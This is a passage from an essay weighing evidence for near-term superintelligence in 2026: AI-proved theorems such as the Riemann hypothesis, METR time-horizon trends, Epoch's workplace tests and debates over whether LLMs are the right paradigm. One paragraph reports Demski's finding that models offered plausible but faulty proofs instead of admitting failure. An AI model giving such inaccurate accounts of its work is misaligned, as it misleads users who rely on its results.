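Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought many of these people were correcting an earlier mistake. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that their AI was speeding up their research, and he asked what anyone had expected an investigation to find. He also warned that some were now overreacting, and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. His criticism applies fairly to people who already believed the companies, since they should have moved their dates when they first heard the claims. People who suspected the companies of exaggerating learned something from METR, because an outside investigator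 has less reason to make Anthropic's AI sound impressive.

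## What the AI systems of 2026 show

Choosing a likelihood ratio requires knowing what AI systems can do. As of 2026, AI models have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century, but they can't do the everyday work of a small research organisation to the standard of its staff.

### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, which have no divisors except 1 and themselves. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, and mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many there are up to any given number. It estimates about 78,628 primes up to a million, 130 more than the true count of 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, this error never grows much faster than the square root of the upper limit, which is 1,000 when the limit is a million. Bernhard Riemann originally stated the hypothesis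 as a claim about where a certain function equals zero. Many other proofs work only if he was right, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge and Claude worked on the proof for about six weeks. Their argument derives from one that Sergei Stepanov used for a similar problem, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov counted points by building a polynomial with a zero repeated many times at each point. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has ten at every point, there can't be more than ten points. Differentiating the polynomial reveals its repeated zeros, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of differentiation, so the method did not carry over to them.

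According to Alpöge's announcement, which Zvi quotes at length, he decided that he and Claude should combine two quite different ideas in a simplified setting, and then identified the matching situation in the real problem. There they replaced the repeated zeros with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude proposed that for a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain should have √X steps. Alpöge gave this as one of tens of such contributions, and wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

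Alpöge chose the direction and the AI supplied much of the mathematics, some of it beyond what he knew. He admits that he doesn't yet understand every argument in the proof. The number theorist Brian Conrad criticised him for releasing it before he fully understood it, according to *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026).

People can know that the proof is correct without understanding it, because a computer has checked it. The computer may have checked the wrong statement, but International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files matched the standard statement of the hypothesis and that the proof used no unproven assumptions. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4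 million lines to 76,000, which should make it easier to read.

The proof is good evidence partly because people had for decades named solving the Riemann hypothesis as a sign of dangerously capable AI. AI had also helped to solve hundreds of other long-standing open problems since September, but a sceptic could suspect that these were simply the ones that happened to suit machines. Zvi also quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said 35 days before the announcement that the Riemann hypothesis needed "something beyond current AI" and suggested a date of perhaps 2050. The proof therefore bears directly on what today's methods can do, and also on how soon more capable AI might arrive.

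The proof may not have been beyond human reach. On the same day, another mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, released an incomplete draft of more than 900 pages after nearly 12 years of work without AI. Conrad, his former doctoral adviser, considers it credible. If Masullo's approach works, people were already close to a proof, and the machine's advantage was mostly speed.

### Three more theorems in two weeks

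On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s (discussed in Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, November 2026). The problem concerns the determinant and the permanent, two similar ways of combining a square grid of numbers into one number. Computers can calculate the determinant of a large grid quickly. The proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it takes grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid.

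A day later OpenAI released a proof about multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. With the method taught in schools, doubling the width of two square matrices multiplies the work by eight. In October OpenAI's AI had found a method that multiplies the work by only about 4.8 for very large matrices, and the new proof established that no method can do better. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026) notes that many researchers had expected the best possible figure to be about four.

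On December 2, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, on the invariant subspace problem. The question is whether every operation of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of that space into itself. Claude constructed an operation that doesn't. An internal model found the argument and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026).

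These results add to the evidence from the Riemann proof. The answer about matrix multiplication contradicted what many experts expected, whereas mathematicians had long believed that the Riemann hypothesis was true. People also seem to have contributed much less to the argument about invariant subspaces than Alpöge did to his. But all four results are in mathematics or close to it. If one improvement in mathematical reasoning produced them all, they are little more than one piece of evidence that AI will surpass people at *everything*.

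### How long a task AI can finish

METR's time horizon covers a wider range of work, though still mostly work with computers. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organization gauges how hard each task is for people by hiring and timing professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average. Most task lengths are an average of the times of those who succeeded. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating its success rate to task length.

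Suppose an agent completes 93 percent of tasks that take a person half an hour, 70 percent of those that take two hours and 30 percent of those that take eight hours. The curve through these points crosses 50 percent at four hours, so the agent's time horizon is four hours. The horizon measures how long the tasks take a person, and an agent is usually several times faster on the tasks it completes.

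Nor does it mean that the agent has an even chance on every four-hour task. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knows which group a task belongs to can rely on it more than the 50 percent figure suggests.

In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. That is a tenfold increase each year. If that rate continued, a model would complete half of all tasks that take a person a working year, about 2,000 hours, by the autumn of 2028. From 2019 to 2025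 the horizon doubled about every seven months, and at that rate models would reach the same point in mid-2030.

The long tasks are the weakest part of the measurement. When METR (2026) updated its task set in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that set, so it needed harder tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who now works at METR, reports a best estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

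Cotra wrote that post because by early March 2026 she thought her own forecast was much too conservative. In January, when the best measured model had a time horizon of about five hours, she had predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Opus 4.6 more than doubled the five-hour figure within weeks. The latest figure, 27 hours, looks close to her forecast, but it comes from harder tasks, so the comparison probably makes her forecast look more accurate than it is.

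Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticizes METR for relying on a very small and biased sample of human testers. If those testers were slow, every time horizon is too long. That would matter less for the trend, because an error that makes every task look twice as long doubles all the horizons without changing the doubling time. But an error that grows with task length would distort the trend, and such an error is hard to rule out because the times for most of the longest tasks are only estimates.

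Witkin's complaint about the tasks is more serious, and METR largely accepts it. Every task must have an answer that a program can mark, few tasks penalize mistakes, and none involves working with or competing against anyone else. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test. METR also gives its human testers little background, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee could do in two hours. Someone who knew the project might need far less time.

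Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, adds that succeeding half the time is a low bar. METR replies that the trend at 80 percent success is very similar, though the horizons are shorter. Marcus also thinks much of the recent gain came from tools such as code interpreters and from software that checks the model's work, not from larger models. This matters more to the view that a bigger network is enough by itself than to the claim that superintelligence will come from today's methods, which include those tools.

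Data from inside the AI companies suggest how much results on the tidy tasks overstate the models' abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That implies a time horizon of a few hours at most, far short of 27 hours. Naam uses such data to argue that the gap between performance on benchmarks and on real work is widening. But the success rate on OpenAI's tasks was only 23 percent in March, so its agents were improving quickly at real work too.

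Of the four claims, the time horizon is the most relevant to whether superintelligence will come soon, because it measures a rate of progress, which a single theorem cannot do. It is also some evidence that today's methods have not yet levelled off, at least on the tasks METR uses. It is almost no evidence on whether superintelligence is possible, because a person could expect the trend to continue to human level and stop there.

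### Why AI still falls short at ordinary work

Staff at Epoch AI tested models on tasks from their own regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard they expect of colleagues. The models had to gather background information and use tools, as an employee would. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average.

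*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models, including the successors of both. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. None of the six met the standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor on one task, analysing a data centre.

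A model can score 82 percent and still fail every task, because a research report that gets most things right but misses the main finding is not fit to publish. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one 82 percent of the time, independently of the others. It will meet all ten only about 14 percent of the time. At 95 percent on each requirement, it would meet all ten about 60 percent of the time. So a modest improvement on individual requirements could suddenly improve the finished work, and a record of no successes could change quickly.

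Epoch is one small organisation, but a test of other kinds of work gave similar results. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects in architecture, animation, audio and other fields, and human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5 percent of projects when the test came out. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 did so on 15.8 percent. That is a sixfold increase, but the AI still did worse than the professional on more than four out of five projects.

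These failures are strong evidence that superintelligence has not yet arrived, and some evidence that it won't arrive within the next year or two. They are weaker evidence about the next twenty years, because models could easily fail in this way in 2026 whether superintelligence was eight or eighty years away.

#### How one model can do both

One reason is that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks suits mathematics far better than it suits choosing a promising research project, where the right answer may not be clear for years. Recent progress fits this explanation. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of the measures it examined, and those three were concentrated in mathematics and programming.

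METR's November tests, which included work that requires judgement, fit it too. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new tests of AI systems, METR's staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Checkable answers also help after training. Suppose each independent attempt at a theorem has a one in a thousand chance of succeeding. Five thousand attempts will almost certainly produce at least one proof, and a proof-checker can find it among the failures. Someone who asks for five thousand research reports has to read them to find the good one. The models are little help with this. Epoch found that they preferred their own output to better human work and tended to settle for their first attempt.

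Many ordinary tasks, unlike proving a theorem, also don't specify exactly what counts as success. A manager who asks for "a short report on data centres" leaves most of the requirements unsaid. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. That is one reviewer's impression of one model, but it would explain why Astra trails Fable 5.2 on Epoch's tasks while matching it on benchmarks.

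Finally, the two kinds of evidence come from different ways of counting. A famous proof is the best result from work on many problems, often with an expert directing it. Epoch averaged results over every task on a list it had chosen beforehand. Both results can be true, just as a student can win an international mathematics prize and get mediocre marks in everything else.

### How this differs from a chess program

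In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, but this did not lead to superintelligence. People who think the systems of 2026 are different usually give three reasons: one training method now produces many skills, adding computation improves the systems, and some results exceed anything people have done. Only the first reason clearly separates today's systems from chess programs.

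Deep Blue could only play chess, but Claude Fable 5.2, the model that leads Epoch's test, can do many kinds of tasks. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a reviewer asked it to turn a small keyboard into a game console. There were apparently no public instructions, so it read the code of existing apps to learn how to control the lights and the knob, then wrote six games. When he asked it to launch a business, it considered 22 ideas and designed a service for equipment sellers, using public agendas from 201 local governments. He concluded that the model was "almost" AGI, with large gaps in some areas.

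A model could have this breadth because it applies a general ability to each new task, or because its developers trained it separately on each kind of task. Developers have deliberately targeted both mathematics and programming. If general ability alone determined performance, the same model should lead in both. But Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's index for mathematics but scored 164 for software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. These differences are small, but they suggest that what developers choose to train on still matters.

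The better evidence for general ability comes from tasks that a model was not explicitly trained to do. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 improved at controlling robots even on such tasks. It scored 64.9 percent on a test with a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6 percent for its predecessor, and beat most AI systems built to control robots. However, the model already had some relevant preparation, because it had read a great deal about robots and written a great deal of code.

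Google DeepMind's AlphaZero already had some of this breadth in 2017, when it used one method to learn chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. But each game needed its own trained network, and learning one game didn't help with the others. A single network now has all the skills, including many that aren't scored the way games are.

#### Whether the gains follow computation

Chess programs also got better with more computation, since a faster computer can look further ahead. So even if today's gains closely followed increases in computation, that would not distinguish today's AI systems from chess programs.

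Capability gains follow computing power only loosely. Letting a model think for longer usually helps. Zvi reports that Fable 5.2 leads one index at its highest and most expensive setting, but ties with its rivals at the next setting down. Larger training runs explain less of the recent progress than one might expect. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (2025), Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report that the best models went from answering about 10 percent of the questions on a very hard mathematics test to about 25 percent in less than a year, largely without larger training runs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 percent on the hardest tier of a later version of that test.

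The acceleration at Anthropic, which Rodriguez dates to around October 2025, supports the same conclusion, because METR ruled out extra computing power as its cause. Computing power may still have driven much of the progress before then, but Kaplan says that algorithms have dominated recent gains, which suggests that computing power was not the main driver.

Better algorithms could keep progress going after companies can no longer afford much larger data centres, which supports the expectation that superintelligence will arrive soon. But relying on better algorithms also makes the timing harder to forecast, because it is much easier to estimate how many chips a company will buy than when its researchers will have their next good idea.

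#### Whether AI has gone beyond the human record

AI systems have proved theorems that nobody had proved before. This matters for the worry that LLMs only repeat what people have written, because the training data contained no proof of the Riemann hypothesis to repeat. The ideas behind a proof could still be old. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating, quoted in Hindustan Times, said that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis used many things people had "toyed with" but had not managed to put together. The proof of the full hypothesis looked completely different to him at first glance.

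But chess and Go programs also went beyond what humans knew. Mathematics resembles those games because a proof-checker can verify a proof automatically, just as a program can check who has won a game. But mathematics is much more open-ended than Go, which has one board and one set of rules. A mathematician can define new objects and borrow methods from distant fields, as Alpöge and Claude did when they used theta lifts in Stepanov's argument.

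The evidence of superhuman results is thinner outside mathematics. The best example in biology is one Anthropic reports about its own model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2. Mythos found a new way to predict the structure of a whole capsid, the protein shell that can carry a gene therapy into the body. It accurately modelled 28 of the 34 capsids it attempted. The discovery is useful, but it is again in a field where people can compare the answer with a known structure.

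Mathematics is the second field, after board games, in which human ability turned out not to be the limit, and it is a far richer one. This weakens doubts that anything could be much more intelligent than a human, and it weakens doubts about today's methods even more. A superhuman chess program gave no reason to expect a superhuman biologist, because none of its skills were useful in biology. An LLM that proves theorems can also read a biology paper and write the code to test an idea from it, so its success in mathematics makes success in biology more likely. How much more likely depends on how well the skills it learned from checkable problems carry over to work that no program can grade.

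## The objection that today's systems are the wrong kind of AI

Some critics accept that AI systems have become far more capable but deny that this brings superintelligence any closer. They think LLMs are the wrong kind of AI, and that improving them won't turn them into the right kind.

The objection is much older than LLMs. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traces it to Dreyfus in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). He accused AI researchers of a "first-step fallacy", a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to assume that AI research has been on a continuous path towards real intelligence since it began, so that any improvement in a program, however trivial, counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards reaching the moon.

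Mitchell found the same assumption in how people described newer systems. Some hailed Deep Blue as the start of an AI revolution, and others called GPT-3 a step towards general intelligence. She thought each narrow success made people overestimate how far the whole field had come, but they kept running into the problem of giving machines common sense.

Monkeys climb trees whether or not anyone will ever reach the moon, so under Bayes' rule a monkey in a tree has a likelihood ratio of one and is no evidence either way. But calling an inference a fallacy doesn't show that AI systems are like the monkey. People know roughly how tall trees grow and how far away the moon is, but nobody knows how far LLMs can go or how far they would have to go to reach superintelligence.

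Critics who name a task that machines won't manage risk being proved wrong. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) mocked Dreyfus for doubting that a computer could move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong, which robots have since learned to do. In 2021 Mitchell listed holding a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, and ChatGPT came out the next year. But she also listed difficult mathematics among the things that had turned out to be easier for them. If she was right, the theorems of 2026 are less surprising than they look, and we might learn more from a robot that could walk down a crowded pavement without bumping into anyone.

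### Whether the trend extends to new ideas

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), the AI safety researchers Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski debated a more precise version of the objection. Demski initially put the probability of AGI by about 2030 at 50 to 60 percent, while Benson-Tilsen put it at about 1 percent.

Demski opened with an argument he called naive. The first GPT model, in 2018, wrote about as well as a child in elementary school, and its successors reached the level of middle school, high school and then, with GPT-4 in 2023, an undergraduate. He argued that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that LLMs learn from text that humans wrote, which explains both why they improved so fast and why they might stop near human level. Demski accepted that this defeated his argument as stated.

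His better answer was that developers had already raised the limit on what models can do twice. A model that only imitates text is limited to what humans can write down in large quantities. Training on human ratings raises the limit to what people can *recognise* as good, and people can often recognise a better answer than they could have written. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks raises it again, because a program can confirm an answer that no human could have produced or judged. Demski expected some of the skill that models gain on these tasks to carry over to other tasks.

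Benson-Tilsen thought this missed his main question. He suspected that people who expect AGI soon reason roughly that AI systems still do badly at truly novel tasks, but the range of tasks they can do keeps widening, so it will soon include the novel ones. He asked what justified the last step. If novel tasks require an ability that LLMs lack, then success at a thousand familiar tasks is no reason to expect success at novel ones. He compared the inference to seeing a carriage drawn by one horse, then two, then four, then eight, and concluding that horses will soon pull a skyscraper. Engineers did later build much more powerful vehicles, but they needed several new inventions first.

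The ability Benson-Tilsen had in mind was coming up with ideas for oneself. A child works out what a chair is mostly by dealing with chairs and then attaches the word to that idea, whereas an LLM gets the idea second-hand. He thought that a strong mind needs a number of ideas about how to learn, that evolution found them through an enormous search, and that researchers have few of them so far.

He also thought people had drawn only one of two lessons from LLMs. A machine's fluent conversation could mean that the machine is more generally intelligent than anyone expected, or that fluent conversation requires less general intelligence than anyone thought. The second possibility lowers the likelihood ratio, because it makes such conversation more probable even if general intelligence is far away. Demski partly agreed, since he had expected a machine that talked this well to understand more.

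But Demski warned that "creativity" is vague enough for a critic to keep redefining it as whatever machines can't yet do. Benson-Tilsen did offer some predictions. He thought that over the next few years, LLMs probably wouldn't independently create many mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians. They also probably wouldn't do insightful science on their own, or perform as well as the LLMs of the time when trained on 1/300 as much data.

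An audience member suggested that Demski was playing whack-a-mole. Each time Benson-Tilsen named a shortcoming, Demski proposed a fix, so he should expect more shortcomings that nobody had named yet. Demski replied that AI researchers can keep doing this for as long as they like, because when an attempt to build a more capable system fails, they can try again. That is a good reason to expect them to succeed eventually, but a weaker reason to expect success by 2030, since each additional shortcoming takes time to fix.

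By the end, Demski had lowered his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2030 to about 30 percent. He thought it would take one or two more changes in training as big as the last two, unless larger models alone proved to be enough before the money for them ran out. Benson-Tilsen still didn't see how anyone could arrive at an estimate as high as 30 percent.

### What the theorems of 2026 change

The two men had agreed that LLMs did badly at anything new. Demski found them excellent as interactive textbooks on category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, but they made basic mistakes as soon as he asked about an idea of his own. When he asked them to prove a new theorem, they gave a plausible proof with a logical error in it, usually because it assumed what it was supposed to prove. Newer models made the same errors in ways that were harder to spot. He guessed that the models knew what a valid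 proof was, but that their training pushed them to give users what they asked for instead of admitting failure.

That shared premise is no longer true. AI systems have since proved several famous theorems, and computers have checked the proofs, so they don't merely look plausible. These results fit Demski's view better than Benson-Tilsen's. Demski had said that AI was now limited by what people can test, and the largest gains came in the field where testing is easiest. In reply to Demski's image of water rising behind a dam, Benson-Tilsen had said that the water came from human text, a second dam upstream that was already fully open, but AI systems have made further gains since then.

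Suppose that in mid-2025 a woman was 80 percent confident that training on human text would keep LLMs near the human level. She thought the chance of theorems like these by the end of 2026 was 5 percent if she was right and 25 percent if she was wrong. The theorems should lower her odds of being right from 4:1 to 4:5, leaving her about 44 percent confident. These numbers are invented, but a person could similarly take the theorems seriously and still think the objection has a good chance of being right.

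One commenter on the debate thought LLMs were hopeless at carrying out plans, since Claude couldn't run a vending machine without making terrible decisions. He had said he would reconsider if time horizons on realistic software tasks passed 8 to 16 hours. METR's latest figure is up to 27 hours. He could still reply that METR's tasks are too tidy to count as realistic, but his objection is weaker than it was in 2025.

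Benson-Tilsen's predictions have held up better than the premise. Proving a theorem is different from inventing a concept, and the theorems proved in 2026 settled questions that people had asked decades earlier. A human also chose the direction of the Riemann proof. Claude's chain of theta lifts may well count as an interesting new idea, but he predicted that there wouldn't be *many*. The models also failed to design useful tests for METR, which supports him because that work takes a sense of what is worth finding out.

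LLMs also need far more text than a person reads in a lifetime. Demski pointed to BabyLM, a research competition in which small models reached the level of GPT-2 after learning from about as much language as a human does. Benson-Tilsen was unimpressed because GPT-2 was a weak model from 2019. This inefficiency matters less in mathematics, where a developer can generate millions of problems for a model to practise on, than in starting an unusual company, which a person gets to try only once.

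He could also repeat his earlier move and say that proving the Riemann hypothesis requires less general intelligence than people thought. He may be right, but superintelligence is defined by performance, and if machines can talk, program and prove great theorems without the missing ability, they may also need it for less of the remaining work than people think. He would now have to argue that some large part of cognitive work, such as choosing good questions, depends on an ability that LLMs lack and that more training won't give them.

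### Critics who expect superintelligence anyway

Byrnes thinks LLMs will never reach superintelligence, but that superintelligence will probably arrive within decades. He expects it to come from a different paradigm (a family of AI methods that share a basic design).

His argument in *Foom & Doom 1* starts from the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which consists of about 100 million units with a similar structure. He believes it is more or less a single general-purpose learning algorithm. For readers who doubt this, he adds that the design of the whole brain has to fit into a fairly small genome, and that it changed little after human ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet humans with this design went on to invent farming, science and rockets. He concludes that there must be a fairly simple algorithm for general intelligence. Nobody knows what it is, and neuroscientists have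 dozens of contradictory theories about what the layers of the cortex do.

Byrnes thinks LLMs lack this algorithm. He expects that they will never found a company and build it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue without help from people, even with more training and better tools, whereas people can do this without help from a more intelligent species. According to him, LLMs get almost all their power from imitating human text, which quickly gives them impressive abilities but no obvious way to go beyond existing human knowledge. Brains don't depend on imitation in this way. Children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language to copy created a new sign language, whereas an LLM trained on text without grammar would never produce grammar.

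Byrnes mostly states his belief about LLMs without defending it, and he admits that he could be wrong. The theorems are evidence that LLMs aren't limited to existing human knowledge, at least in mathematics. They are weaker evidence against his prediction about companies, which involves years of decisions that no program can grade. His claim that a better algorithm exists doesn't depend on what LLMs do. The brain is good evidence that some algorithm produces general intelligence from far less data than LLMs use, but it is weaker evidence that the algorithm is simple, since a short genome can direct the growth of something very complicated.

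One objection is that somebody would have found a much better method by now if one existed. Byrnes answers that people sometimes overlook valuable ideas for a long time, as they did with wheels on suitcases. In June 2025, he also gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody had proved it despite a million-dollar prize, but that didn't mean the proof had to be extraordinarily complicated.

He guesses that the new paradigm will arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years", but adds that nobody knows. He reminds people who think that is too soon that LLMs went from not existing to GPT-4 in the five years after 2018, and that deep learning was a minor research area until 2012. To people who think it is too late, he says that 2050 isn't far enough away for anyone to be confident that researchers will have succeeded by then.

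According to Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), two better-known critics, LeCun and Marcus, both think the field took a wrong turn with LLMs. LeCun believes the first AGI may still use deep learning, the broader method of training networks with many layers, while Marcus expects it to combine ideas from deep learning with something else.

LeCun's remark to Musk about teenage drivers fits this position, because teenagers learn about the physical world from very little practice. Marcus has made a similar point with the game of charades, an example Mitchell cites. Charades is easy for people but requires acting, language and a grasp of what other players are thinking. Yet if Marcus is right that much recent progress came from tools such as code interpreters, developers have already begun to combine deep learning with other methods, and it may be hard to say whether the first AGI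 is a new paradigm or an LLM with many additions.

Byrnes, LeCun, Marcus and Benson-Tilsen all doubt that today's systems will lead to AGI, but they don't rule AGI out. Benson-Tilsen put the chance that the leading companies' current work would produce AGI by 2030 at under 4 percent, and still wanted all research aimed at AGI to stop immediately because of the danger. So a person can consistently believe that someone will build superintelligence and that LLMs won't lead to it. Evidence that LLMs are about to stall would be a good argument against expecting superintelligence from today's methods, but Byrnes could accept it without changing his mind.

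### Whether learning a human mind from data is too hard

The most ambitious version of the objection is a mathematical proof. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that human thought is a form of computation and that a machine could in principle reproduce it. But they argue that nobody can build such a machine in practice by training it on data, because the computation required grows impossibly fast. They call any system built in the next few decades a "decoy" at best, however human it seems.

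"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" describes an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can use any method of machine learning, including ones nobody has invented yet. She can also collect as many perfect examples as she likes of what people do in different situations. Her task is to find a program of limited length that behaves roughly as people do. In any situation, the program only has to pick something a person might do, and to manage this noticeably more often than random guessing would.

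The proof links her task to a problem that computer scientists already know to be hard. The problem is to tell whether a short program can predict a source of data perfectly or no short program can do appreciably better than a coin toss, given a guarantee that one of the two is true. If Dr. Ingenia's method could learn from any data, she could run it on this source and check whether the resulting program did better than a coin toss. But the problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast way of solving it would also give a fast way of solving a huge range of other problems that no one has been able to solve quickly. Almost all computer scientists believe that no such method exists, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Dr. Ingenia can't have one.

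If the proof were correct, it would matter more than any evidence from current systems. Someone who accepted it would give human-level AI from machine learning a prior probability close to zero, and even strong evidence would barely raise that probability.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the proof. The hard problem involves data from almost any source, including sources designed to be unpredictable, such as a good encryption program. Dr. Ingenia only has to learn from human behaviour, which is full of structure. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, for example, and their sentences mostly follow the rules of grammar. The proof establishes that no method can learn from *every* source, which computer scientists had known since the 1980s. It doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the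 sources that no method can learn.

Guerzhoy illustrates the problem by replacing "human-like behaviour" in the proof with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a collection of labelled photographs. Every step works as well as before, so the proof would show that no machine can feasibly learn to label those photographs, even though machines learned to do so in 2012. A similar substitution would "prove" that a machine can't learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

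The 2012 system succeeded using a type of network that suits natural images, so it didn't have to search blindly through every possible program. Guerzhoy calls this built-in head start an inductive bias. To repair the proof, someone would have to show that no such head start could help with human behaviour. That would first require a precise mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has.

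Guerzhoy doubts one possible repair to the argument, which says that people can carry out almost any procedure, including unpredictable ones, so their behaviour must contain some data that no machine can learn. People can hold very little in their heads, so they would need pen and paper for such a procedure. If the written steps are part of the data, the learning problem may become much easier.

He doesn't claim to have proved that machines can learn human-like behaviour, and it may be too hard. But his reply removes the reason for a prior near zero, so the abilities of today's systems count as evidence again. The proof he is answering also concerns a machine that behaves like a person, which a superintelligence doesn't have to do. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without studying any human games, and an AI might cure a disease in a way no human would.

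### How soon another paradigm could come

Even if LLMs are the wrong kind of AI, the right kind may not be far away. Alexander argues that people who say AGI needs a new paradigm are too quick to conclude that it is far off. He asks how large an advance they think is missing, and how long ago the last one of that size happened.

He then applies Lindy's law to the answer. LLMs date from 2017, when researchers invented the transformer, the network design that LLMs still use. That makes the paradigm nine years old, so an equally large advance has a 25 percent chance of arriving within the next three years and a 50 percent chance within the next nine.

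The rule treats the present as a random moment in the gap between one advance and the next. There is then a one in four chance that the present falls in the last quarter of the gap. If it does, the nine years so far are at least three-quarters of the total, so the whole gap is no longer than 12 years and at most three remain. In general:

chance of an equal advance within *t* years = *t* / (age of the paradigm + *t*)

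For three years, this gives 3/12. The table also includes multi-layer neural networks, which Alexander dates to 1967, in case the missing idea is even more basic than deep learning.

| Size of the missing advance | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMs | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 69% |
| Deep learning | 16 years | about 5 years | 16 years | 56% |
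| Multi-layer networks | 59 years | about 20 years | 59 years | 25% |

So the answer depends heavily on what is missing. LeCun's view belongs near the top of the table and Marcus's perhaps in the middle. Benson-Tilsen thinks AGI needs several ideas of a kind that most scientists never have, which would put his view at the bottom or below it.

The assumption that the present is a random moment works badly soon after an advance. In 2018 the transformer was one year old, so the rule gave a 75 percent chance of an equally large advance by 2021, but Alexander's own list of landmarks has nothing between 2017 and 2022. Laplace's rule has the same fault, which is why it gave even odds of AGI within a year of the Dartmouth conference.

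The average pace of past advances gives a lower estimate than Lindy's law. Alexander lists three advances at least as large as LLMs in the roughly 70 years since the first neural networks in the 1950s. If such advances arrive at random at that average rate, the chance of another within three years is about 12 percent, compared with 25 percent under Lindy's law. But 12 percent may be too low, because the average includes the 43 years between multi-layer networks and modern deep learning, when there were far fewer researchers and much slower computers. Alexander thinks the growing number of researchers roughly cancels out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and that AI's help with research will speed up progress. I trust the 25 percent only as a rough guide, but it is enough to show that even if LLMs won't lead to superintelligence, it isn't necessarily decades away.

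Another advance as large as LLMs may also not be enough, since the critics think LLMs themselves fell short. If the next one has an even chance of being sufficient, the 25 percent chance falls to about 12 percent. Researchers would then need time to develop it, although Alexander expects this to go faster than it did with LLMs. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, mostly because companies had to build up their computing power, which they now have.

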